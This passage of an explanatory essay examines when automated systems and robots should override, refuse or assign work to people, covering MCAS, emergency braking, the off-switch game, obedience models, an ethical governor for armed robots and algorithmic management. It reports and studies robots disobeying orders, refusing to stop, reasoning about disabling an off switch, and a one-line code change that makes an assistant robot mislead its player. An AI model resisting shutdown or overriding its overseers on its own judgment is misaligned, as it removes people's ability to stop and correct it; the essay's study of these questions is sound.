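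Investigators disagreed about the causes. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the most probable cause and calls its activation "unrecoverable". The NTSB objected that the report left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French investigation agency BEA, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the sensor damage and MCAS. These accounts are partly compatible, since a bird could have started a failure that the software made much worse and the crew did not stop. Whichever account is right, telling operators about MCAS did not prevent a second crash.

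Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, World of Aviation reported. A disagreement between them is a reason to keep the software from acting.

### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking is far more common than any of these aircraft systems, so researchers can compare large numbers of vehicles with and without it. The newest large study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The non-profit MITRE linked these records to police crash reports from 16 states.

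The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as a measure of exposure, assuming that its own emergency brake has no effect on these. If, for example, cars without the system hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are struck from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as weather, driver age and vehicle type.

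| System and type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: all front-to-rear crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Emergency braking: front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Emergency braking: front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian braking: injury crashes with people outside vehicles | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
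| Lane-departure warning only: one car leaving the road | 2% | −0.5 to 4.7% |
| Lane-departure warning and lane-keeping: one car leaving the road | 5% | 3.1 to 7.4% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by about half, and newer cars did better than older ones. The effect was much smaller for pedestrians, which shows that a system can do well at one task and less well at another, even when both involve the same brakes. The study counted a car as equipped even if the driver had turned the system off, so the systems may work better when switched on than these figures suggest.

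Every car with automatic emergency braking also had a forward-collision warning, so the 49.1 percent is the effect of both together and doesn't show how much better braking is than a warning. The lane results come closer to a direct comparison. A warning alone had no clear effect on crashes, while a warning combined with a system that steers the car back into its lane reduced them. But the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that steering helps more than warning.

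PARTS did not measure false activations, and its method could hide some of the harm they do. If a car brakes for no reason and is struck from behind, the study counts that crash towards its measure of exposure, not as harm caused by emergency braking. This makes emergency braking look more effective than it is. If false braking caused equipped cars to be struck from behind 5 percent more often, for example, the true reduction in crashes with the car ahead would be 46.6 percent instead of 49.1.

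Boigon (2024) reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* that US regulators were investigating false activations of automatic emergency braking, and that carmakers expected a stricter standard to cause more of them. Carmakers have an interest in looser rules, but their prediction fits the usual trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

The harm from false braking also depends on the vehicle. Sudden braking can throw standing bus passengers off their feet, so a false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a car may be too high for a bus. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, developed a way to find false braking events in recorded data from city buses. Crash reductions measure only the benefit of automatic braking, so comparing it with warning the driver also requires the false-alarm rate.

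### What separates the good cases from the bad

Auto GCAS and emergency braking have narrow tasks, and almost everyone wants the result they aim for. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it differed partly in how much harm it could do by acting mistakenly. An unnecessary pull-up usually just interrupts a fighter pilot's manoeuvre, and unnecessary braking usually just jolts the passengers. Pushing an airliner's nose down soon after take-off can kill everyone aboard, so it requires much stronger evidence that the danger is real.

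Short interventions limit the damage only if their effects do not build up. Each MCAS activation was brief, but the crew only partly corrected it, so the stabiliser ended up further out of position each time. Designers need to limit the total effect of repeated interventions as well as the length of each one.

Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have made the Lion Air fault obvious, because their readings differed by 21 degrees. But at Überlingen, one crew had two independent sources and still chose the wrong one. Independent sources help only if the team knows beforehand what to do when the sources conflict. The safe response was for MCAS to do nothing when the sensors disagreed, and for both crews at Überlingen to follow TCAS.

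Disclosure has to give people knowledge they can use in the few seconds they have. The Lion Air crew had no information about MCAS. Boeing had informed Ethiopian Airlines about it, and the Tupolev's pilots had trained on TCAS, but neither the information nor the training was enough. Reading a manual was also not enough for drivers in Muslim and Itoh's simulator.

People should be able to take back control by doing what they naturally do in an emergency. Pilots pull back on the column when their aircraft dives, but on the 737 MAX this no longer stopped the stabiliser. The cutout switches did stop it, but only if the crew had worked out what was wrong. Boeing's analysis in effect assumed that crews would almost certainly override the system successfully, but two out of three did not.

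### From vehicles to open-ended teamwork

Investigators study machines after something has gone wrong, and developers publish accounts of rescues, so comparing the 737 MAX with Auto GCAS helps explain why an intervention succeeds or fails but cannot show how often machines should overrule people. The differences between these cases are also easier to see in hindsight, and four systems are too few to show which difference matters most. The braking study avoids some of these problems because it compares cars with and without the system, but it covers only a few kinds of crash.

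All of these systems are designed to prevent a collision or a loss of control, which pilots, drivers and designers agree is bad. Some decisions in the imagined rescue team are similar. A robot that cuts the power to Tomas's saw when it detects gas has a narrow task and a few seconds to act. Its designers could give it a second gas sensor and let Tomas restore the power.

The comparison with vehicles no longer holds if the robot orders Tomas to leave one patient for another. A patient may die whichever choice is made, and the team may disagree about who should come first. Tomas may have learned something from talking to his patient that no sensor can detect. Nobody will be able to tell afterwards what would have happened if he had stayed, whereas people can tell what would have happened if an aircraft had not pulled out of a dive.

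## When a robot may refuse or set aside an order

The aircraft and cars described so far intervened in what a person was doing. A robot teammate more often receives orders, and the team has to decide whether the robot must always follow them. Schermerhorn and Scheutz described a case in which the leader's order would wreck the team's mission, and a milder one in which the robot cannot reach the leader and must either wait or act without permission.

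In one experiment, students worked with a robot on an imaginary planet. Each student measured rock formations by finding boxes in a room and solving the multiplication problems inside. Only the robot could detect where the signal was strong enough to send the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted 240 seconds, and sending the results took 15. If the team sent nothing in time, the run failed. A student busy with multiplication could easily forget the clock, or order the robot to do something else when it needed to transmit.

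### When transmitting outranked obeying

As described earlier, the robot ranked its goals by importance (benefit minus cost) times urgency. Schermerhorn and Scheutz set the benefit of every goal at 1800. Obeying commands had a cost of 600 and a constant urgency of 0.5, so its priority was always (1800 − 600) × 0.5, or 600. Transmitting the data had a cost of 200, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 at the start to 0.46 at the deadline. After t seconds, its priority was

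(1800 − 200) × 0.46 × t/240

This reaches 600 when t is about 196, which matches the 195 seconds that Schermerhorn and Scheutz report. From then on, with about 44 seconds left, the robot would start transmitting even if the student wanted something else. They report that the goal of finding a good place to transmit from took effect earlier, at 150 seconds, so the robot might disobey at any time in the last 90 seconds.

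Whether the robot disobeyed depended on numbers its designers had chosen. At the deadline, the priority of transmitting was 736. If they had set the urgency of obeying at 0.62 instead of 0.5, obeying would have had a priority of 744, and the robot would never have put transmitting first. The team could not have guessed this from watching the robot follow orders in the first two minutes.

### How the students responded

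Ten students each did three runs with this robot and three with a version that acted only on commands. The robot was a simulation shown on a screen, but the students believed they were controlling a real one in another room. A person listening next door typed in their spoken commands, so that the students would not mistake a misheard order for a refusal. When the robot refused an order, it gave a reason, for example that it could not stop because it was looking for a place to transmit.

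| Average per student | Robot that could disobey | Robot that only followed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands", from 1 to 9 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| "Acted like a member of the team", from 1 to 9 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The robot that could disobey transmitted far more often and needed fewer commands than the version that could not. The students also got more measurements right with it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The robot refused orders from nine of the ten students, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other version.

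That last result is hard to interpret because the other robot never disobeyed and still scored 4.7 for appearing to disobey. The students may have been rating how well the robot did what they wanted, whatever the reason. The robot that could disobey was also the only one that could search and transmit without an order, and this initiative may account for most of the improvement. A robot that started transmitting by itself but stopped when told to might have done just as well.

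The study's most important limit is that the robot's disobedience always served a goal that the students shared. Schermerhorn and Scheutz left "incompetent autonomy", their term for a robot's independent decisions harming the team, for later work. Their results suggest that people will tolerate disobedience that helps them, but don't show whether people would notice harmful disobedience in time to stop it. They also thought that people might be much less relaxed about a disobedient robot in the same room.

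### Why an uncertain robot should let a person stop it

A robot with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot would still have a reason to let a person switch it off.

In this model, the robot can carry out its plan without giving the person a chance to object, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but has no access to the value of U. The person knows U, at least approximately, and tends to choose accordingly.

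Suppose the rescue robot from the earlier example plans to lift a beam off a trapped victim. It calculates an 80 percent chance that lifting the beam is worth +10 and a 20 percent chance that the beam is supporting a wall, which would make lifting it worth −20. Lifting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for Idris, who knows whether the beam supports the wall and never makes a mistake, he allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

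Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot can infer from being switched off that the plan was bad.

People make mistakes, however. If Idris chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 as long as he is wrong less than a third of the time. A more confident robot is less willing to let a person stop it. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once seems to be worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5 − 10.5e, so it will wait only if Idris is wrong less than about 10 percent of the time.

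This is dangerous if the robot's confidence is mistaken. If Idris is wrong 20 percent of the time and the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, it will lift the beam without asking. If the true chance is only 80 percent, acting is worth 4, while waiting would have been worth 5.6.

The paper itself uses a more realistic kind of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

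Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the plan, so the first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows the plan's real value. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has much better information about what it should do than the toddler does. Making every robot extremely uncertain would not solve the problem, because such robots would be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between too little uncertainty and too much.

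The model leaves out some things that matter in a real team. In the model, waiting does no harm, although in the emergencies discussed earlier even half a second could be too long. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

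### What a robot gives up by always obeying

An off switch lets a person stop a robot, but most orders tell a robot to do something. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the worse an order is, the less likely they are to give it. The robot shares the person's interests but has to infer them from the orders. After each order, it can comply or do something else.

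They compared this robot with one that always obeys, and defined its autonomy advantage as the extra value it achieves on average. The advantage is never negative if the robot makes the best use of what it has learned, because it can always choose to comply and departs from an order only when it expects something else to be better. Unless the person is perfectly rational, the robot will do better to disobey some orders. The worse the person is at giving orders, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

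All this assumes that the robot has the right model of what people can want. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with wrong models, using ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model was missing features disobeyed too much and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

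For example, suppose Vera can send the robot by two routes. Route A scores 8 for speed, but the vibration could bring down a slab. That risk counts for −10, so the route's true value is −2. Route B scores 5 for speed and carries no such risk. Vera orders B. The robot has learned from earlier orders that she values speed, but its model doesn't include vibration. It calculates that A is better by 3 points, treats her order as a mistake, and takes A, which is actually worse by 7.

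Features missing from the robot's model weaken the case for disobedience considerably, because they make a sensible order look like a human error. The robot is then most likely to disobey when the person knows something it cannot represent. More orders from the person won't necessarily help, since the robot can only interpret them using the features it already has.

Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders, for instance, and checks separately for each one whether some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If the model is complete, nearly every order should pass. If many fail, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features without worsening those of robots with complete models. They also preferred a simpler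 way of estimating preferences to the theoretically best one, partly because the simpler one still works if the robot misjudges how often the person makes mistakes.

One study concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The study had no human participants, and its model includes only one person. If Vera gives an order that is good for her but bad for her teammate Tomas, a robot that works out exactly what she wants will still harm him.

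### Orders that would harm someone

Scheutz's argument for refusal concentrates on harm that the person giving the order may not intend. *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, his article in Scientific American, describes a kitchen robot that is told to pick up a knife and walk forward while it is standing behind a chef, and a car whose owner tells it to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it. Obeying either order would cause harm, so a robot has to predict the results of its actions, look for a safe way to comply, and refuse if there isn't one.

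Scheutz's laboratory gave its robot a general rule that allows it to refuse an order if the action could possibly cause harm. The rule is too weak because it permits refusal but doesn't require it, so a robot that reversed over the dog would not have broken the rule. It is also too broad. Almost any action could possibly cause harm, so the robot could refuse nearly every order. A workable version would have to take into account how likely and how serious the harm is, and what will happen if the robot does nothing.

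Refusing can cause harm. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, described a care robot looking after a person who can barely move. The patient is in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. It knows the medication would be safe. Giving it would break the supervisor's rule, but refusing would make the patient suffer for no benefit.

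Scheutz argued that simple additions to the software would not solve such problems. A robot with a list of forbidden actions might do nothing when doing nothing is wrong. If designers also forbade inaction, every option might be forbidden. If they told the robot to choose the option with the best overall score, someone would have to decide how to weigh pain against a broken rule, or a life against the energy needed to carry a wounded person to hospital. He thinks robots need to reason explicitly about duties and norms, and to justify afterwards any rule they break, as a human carer might.

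The example supports his view less strongly than it seems to, because we are told that the medication is safe. A real robot could be wrong about this, perhaps because a nurse gave the patient a dose an hour ago and hasn't recorded it. The supervisor's rule exists for such cases. A better solution may be for the supervisor to decide in advance what the robot may give when the connection fails, which would relieve the pain without letting the robot decide which rules to break.

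### A veto on lethal force

Some designers have tried to build refusal into a robot as a separate component. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and it checks every proposal to use lethal force.

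The governor first checks the proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and suppresses the attack if it violates any of them. It then checks whether the robot's orders require it to use force, and suppresses the attack if they don't. Finally, it searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to hit the target with as little damage to civilians as possible. If the damage would still be out of proportion to the target's military importance, the robot doesn't fire.

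Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside a marked zone finds such a group at a funeral. When its control software proposes an attack, the governor classifies the cemetery as a protected cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports the reason so that the commander can be told.

The scenario shows that the rule works once the robot has correctly identified the soldiers and the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately enough in most situations. If the governor mistakes a wedding for a group of soldiers, it will apply the rules for soldiers to the wedding guests.

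They designed a second safeguard, a number they call "guilt", though they do not suggest that the robot feels anything. The number rises if an attack does more damage to civilians than the robot predicted, or if operators criticise its actions. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum, it can use none until people have reviewed the mission. Operators may be able to lift this restriction, but only if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. This lets people make the final decision but makes it harder for them to override the robot casually.

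### Turning ethical software to harmful ends

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, objected that software able to protect people can easily be made to harm them. They based their experiment on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One small humanoid robot stood in for the human player and walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. A second, the assistant, knew the answer and could do nothing, point at a button, or go to one itself.

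The assistant predicted the result of each option and gave it a score. In the ethical version, the score depended only on how well the player would do, so the assistant pointed out the correct button whenever the player headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the score depended on how well the assistant would do. The assistant then went to the correct button itself, blocking the player if necessary. When they changed the line again to use the negative of the player's score, the assistant directed the player to the wrong button.

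They argued that dishonest manufacturers, careless users or hackers could make similar changes to real robots. Encryption would help, and so would having a robot switch off its ethical software if a secure server can't verify its rules, but they doubted that these measures would stop determined attackers. They concluded that the risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars.

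The experiment shows how small the change can be, but not how easily an attacker could make it, because Vanderelst and Winfield already had full access to the code. The player also always followed the assistant's directions, whereas a person might become suspicious after losing a few times. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a robot without ethical software can still be hacked and used to hurt people, although they think this takes more work.

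Their objection applies more strongly to some designs than to others. A component that can only block actions is relatively safe, because disabling it leaves the robot no more dangerous than it was without the component. The part of Arkin's governor that searches for the least harmful attack is more worrying, since reversing its score would make it search for the most harmful one. This is a reason to keep a robot's power to refuse separate from any software that predicts how people will react and chooses actions to influence them.

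### Recent proposals for AI teammates and models

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argued that most cooperative AI systems still follow instructions too readily, even when doing so is unsafe or defeats the instruction's purpose. She proposed studying disobedience as an ability in its own right, with different forms at different levels of autonomy. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a game in which a human leader moves first and a machine responds. It notes that the machine has to estimate what the person intends and knows. This matters because a person who gives a dangerous order may need a warning, or may already know about the danger and have good reasons for the order.

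Some companies are putting more weight on obedience, at least when people want to stop a machine. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using it to train models. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the revised version to guide development from 2027.

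The code covers AI models in general, but it would matter for a robot that used one to interpret orders and plan its actions. It also requires models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical or biological weapons. A model that followed the code would sometimes refuse to act but would never resist being stopped.

In the off-switch game, a robot may be right to ignore someone who makes bad decisions, but it has to judge how reliable the person is and could get this wrong. Designers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand who has access to the switch. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to assess a toddler's judgement if its off button is out of the toddler's reach.

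### Whether refusal is easier to justify than override

Refusal usually leaves people free to act. If the robot won't cut the pipe, Vera still can, so a refusal based on a false gas reading delays the team by only a few minutes. But if the robot cuts the power to Tomas's saw, he can't continue until someone restores it. Refusal also requires less knowledge, because the robot only has to judge that its own action would be harmful, not what a person should do instead. And refusal doesn't require the robot to be a moral agent with a conscience, since designers can have good reasons to build a machine that won't do certain things.

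This advantage disappears when nobody else can do the job. The patient who can barely move cannot fetch the pills, and the students had no other way to transmit their data. If the robot is the only one strong enough to lift a slab, its refusal determines the outcome as firmly as an override would. In such cases, designers should require as much evidence for a refusal as for an override.

It also matters whether the order is to start or to stop. A robot that refuses to start moving stays where it is, but one that refuses to stop keeps acting against a person's wishes, which is a case of override. The robot in the 2009 experiment did this when it told students that it couldn't stop. That was harmless on a screen, but it could be dangerous with a strong robot arm working next to a patient. The arguments for refusing harmful orders therefore give very little support to ignoring an order to stop.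 Stopping can be dangerous too, for example if the robot is holding up a slab, but designers can make the stop command freeze the arm in place instead of cutting its power.

When a robot refuses an order, it should immediately tell people so and explain why. Otherwise Vera may think the robot is cutting the pipe. Her response is also useful evidence. She may not have known about the gas when she gave the order. If she repeats it after hearing the reading, she may know someone has already shut off the supply, or she may have decided to take the risk. The robot should usually comply if the risk is only to her. If an explosion could also kill Tomas and his patient, she can't accept that risk on their behalf, and the robot has good reason to keep refusing unless she can explain why the reading is wrong.

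## When a robot assigns work to people

A robot that assigns work decides what its human teammates will do, sometimes for a whole shift, whereas a robot that refuses an order decides only what it will do itself. Lives rarely depend on how work is assigned, and there is usually time to discuss it, so the arguments about reaction time don't apply. The main argument for letting robots assign work is that dividing it up efficiently is a hard calculation that computers do well, and the main argument against is that people have an interest in deciding how they work.

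In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested how much control people want to keep over assigning work.

### Building a Lego model with a robot co-leader

Each participant worked with a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters, and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The team had to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, first fetching and inspecting the parts and then building with them, which made 16 jobs. The participant and the assistant could do both, but the robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit. Team members had to take turns at two fetching stations, and they had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

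The experimenters first timed each of the 24 participants on every job. Each participant then did three runs, in an order that varied from person to person. In one run, the robot allocated all the jobs. In another, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining run, the participant allocated all the jobs. The robot always decided the order of the jobs and told people when to start, so no participant controlled the whole schedule.

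To allocate jobs, the robot used a scheduling program called Tercio. The aim was to make the busiest team member's workload as small as possible:

minimise, over all allocations, the largest value of Σ C(a, i) · A(a, i) for any team member a

Here C(a, i) is the time that team member a needs for job i, and A(a, i) is 1 if a gets that job and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three team members have 400, 350 and 300 seconds of work. Moving a 40-second job from the busiest member to the least busy reduces the largest workload from 400 to 360 seconds. Tercio tried 25 allocations, ordered the jobs in each, and used the best schedule it found.

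| Average, in seconds | Robot allocates | Shared | Participant allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 30 | 108 | 315 |
| Assembly | 520 | 564 | 582 |
| Total | 550 | 672 | 897 |
| Work assigned to the participant | 352 | 399 | 401 |

The team was fastest when the robot allocated the work. This saved 347 seconds compared with the participant allocating everything, 285 from faster planning and 62 from faster assembly. A factory that plans once and follows the same schedule all day would gain little from faster planning, so the 11 percent cut in assembly time is the better guide to what it might save. Practice cut assembly time by about as much, from an average of 585 seconds in a participant's first run to 519 in the third, whoever allocated the work. Participants allocated the whole team's work only once, so they might have become much quicker at it with practice.

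### Participants preferred the robot's schedule

Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the work, and least willing if they had to allocate it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best, because they could pick their own jobs without having to plan everyone else's. The time participants spent idle had no clear connection with which arrangement they preferred.

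The instructions may have encouraged this preference. Participants had to plan and finish the work as quickly as possible. In an earlier account of the experiment, which Boeing helped to fund, Gombolay and colleagues reported telling them that the manufacturer had bought the robot to improve productivity. Someone who accepts speed as the goal has a good reason to prefer the fastest planner, but that preference doesn't show that they would choose speed over having a say.

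In a second experiment, a human co-leader took the robot's place and fetched kits at the same slow pace. The co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while an experimenter generated the schedules with Tercio. Participants thought that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and understood them more than the robot did. But they cared less about who allocated the work, which affected answers to only two of the 21 questions asked after each run, compared with nine when the co-leader was a robot. Those two questions were about how satisfied participants were with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible.

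One explanation is that a slow robot that can only fetch isn't much help as a teammate, so planning made it more useful, whereas participants valued a human co-leader in any case. If so, the preference reflects what the robot was good at more than a wish to take orders from it.

### Taking on more work, and the people who disagreed

Participants gave themselves more work than the robot gave them. *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay and Shah, 2014) reports average increases of about 14 percent when participants allocated everything and 13 percent when they chose only their own jobs (last row of the table). This tendency disappeared with a human co-leader, and people who chose only their own jobs took on about 11 percent less than the program would have given them.

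Gombolay and Shah suggested that participants might not have trusted their teammates, or might have been generous or wanted an important role. The 2015 paper favours the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. That explanation is less convincing here because participants had a list of how long each team member needed for each job.

Sharing the decision also changed how people worked with their teammates. Participants who allocated all the work often had a teammate fetch the parts they needed, while those who chose only their own jobs more often fetched parts themselves. Gombolay and Shah thought that separating people's work like this slowed the team down. This may partly explain why the shared arrangement did worse than expected, and a better way of sharing decisions might avoid the problem.

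Some participants disagreed with the majority. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another wanted to choose jobs because some were more fun, even if the team took slightly longer. Others suggested that the robot should assign the work but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. An employer can't answer these objections by citing an average preference for robot allocation, because the people who raised them would have to work under the same system as everyone else.

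### What people knew about their own team

Gombolay and colleagues concluded in 2015 that robots should have as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) describes their later experiments, which give reasons to be more cautious.

In one experiment, 20 students built the same kind of model, each under only one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenters stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do next. Each job that a participant wrongly listed or left out counted as one error.

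When asked what everyone was doing at that moment, participants made 2.13 errors on average if the robot had allocated the work, 1.00 if they had allocated it themselves, and 0.67 if they had shared the decision. When asked what everyone had done so far, they made 7.88, 3.38 and 6.67 errors respectively. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, and each group had only about seven people. But compared with people who had left the allocation to the robot, those who had done it themselves knew more about what the team had done so far, and those who had shared the decision knew more about what the team was doing at that moment.

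This qualifies the first result because the 2015 experiment measured speed only when everything went to plan. If the robot breaks down, someone has to reassign its jobs, and a person who doesn't know what the team has finished will probably do this badly. The experimenters ended the session after the questions, so they did not measure how well anyone recovered from a breakdown. Gombolay and colleagues recommended that people keep the main authority over scheduling when they will probably have to step in, or when poor awareness would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they thought it safe to leave scheduling to the robot.

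Two further experiments tested whether people care which jobs they get. In one, 18 participants said whether they preferred fetching or building, and the robot then followed their preference, ignored it or did the opposite. Participants most wanted to work again with the robot that followed their preference. In the other, the experimenters also varied how busy participants were. People thought better of the robot and the team when they had jobs they liked, and also when they had more to do.

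Participants were also more likely to believe that the team had worked as fast as possible when they were busy with jobs they liked, even though all the schedules took about the same time. The participants in the 2015 study did not know their times either, so they may have called the robot's schedule efficient partly because they had enjoyed the run.

Together, the experiments suggest that people will let a robot allocate work but still care about which jobs they get. An employer therefore cannot infer from the 2015 result that workers have no preferences. A robot can take those preferences into account and still make the final decision.

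### From a short trial to a job

Each run took about 15 minutes, and a whole session took about 90. Gombolay and colleagues pointed out that their participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their livelihoods to robots, and that factory workers might feel differently after working with a robot every day for years.

Even if factory workers gave the same answers, a preference would not amount to consent. Consent requires knowing what an arrangement involves and being able to refuse it without serious loss or change one's mind later. The participants knew what a single run involved and could go home afterwards. A warehouse worker may have to accept the robot's assignments or lose the job, and can't know on the first day how the employer will use the data the robot collects.

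The experiment also left out most of what makes a work assignment important. It had no effect on anyone's pay, hours, promotion or chance of dismissal. Allocating the work was an unfamiliar puzzle that one participant described as a headache, whereas an experienced supervisor may be proud of doing it well. A boring job in the Lego trial lasted only a few minutes, so the trial could not reveal the complaint of a worker who gets the same boring job every day.

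An employer could get better evidence by running a trial for several months, letting workers return to the old arrangement, and asking them again once the novelty had worn off. It could also ask workers who had left.

### What workers may lose

In *Robots in the Workplace*, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers identify five things that make work meaningful: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising and developing skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. They argue that robots can increase or reduce each of these. They discuss robots in general, but a robot that assigns work directly affects several of the five.

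The clearest loss for workers is discretion. In warehouses that use voice-picking, workers are told through a headset which shelf to go to and what to take, so they have few decisions left to make. The same software can help team leaders plan and give them more time for coaching. One system can therefore make supervisors' jobs more interesting and pickers' jobs less so, a difference that an average satisfaction score for the whole workplace would hide.

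Workers may also lose the chance to learn. An efficient schedule tends to give each job to whoever does it fastest, and people who never do a job don't get faster at it. In the 2017 experiments, the assistant was usually better at building than the participant, so the most efficient schedule tended to leave the participant fetching parts. Yet 14 of the 18 people asked preferred to build. Over a year of such schedules in a factory, the assistant would become an expert builder while the participant learned very little. Designers could have the scheduler set aside time for learning, but the schedule would then be slower in the short run.

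Recognition is harder to build into software than scheduling. Participants felt more appreciated by the human co-leader than by the robot, even though the same program had written both schedules. An employer that replaces a supervisor with a robot may keep the quality of the planning but lose the sense of appreciation that workers valued.

A further objection is that the robot treats people as resources to be scheduled. The formula above does this, since it represents each person, like the robot, as a list of times. But a human manager with a spreadsheet can treat staff the same way, and designers can add other factors to the formula. In one of the 2017 experiments, for example, the scheduler could assign participants at most one job of the kind they disliked.

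The objection is stronger when a worker has a reason that the designers didn't anticipate. Someone with a sore wrist may need to avoid building today, and someone else may want to work beside a colleague who has just had bad news. A good supervisor can listen to such reasons and change the schedule, but a robot can't if its model doesn't include them, much as the robot in the earlier route example couldn't account for vibration.

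Small technical choices can also affect how hard people work. In the Lego experiments, the scheduler allowed for participants working 25 percent faster than in training, so that those who improved with practice would not have to wait for their next job. This was harmless in a laboratory, but an employer could use the same setting as a target and discipline anyone who missed it.

### Evidence from workplaces

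Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, as managers used to do, according to an OECD definition quoted in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). The software often runs on a phone, without any robot, but it has the same authority over people and has had it for much longer than any laboratory robot.

Recent evidence on automated work assignment comes mostly from delivery and taxi apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research that Human Rights Watch conducted in a dozen countries and published in May 2026. Drivers were formally free to refuse rides, but said they had accepted some they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, reported in 2025, nearly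 a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, which would mean that roughly 15 of every 100 people surveyed had their accounts wrongly deactivated.

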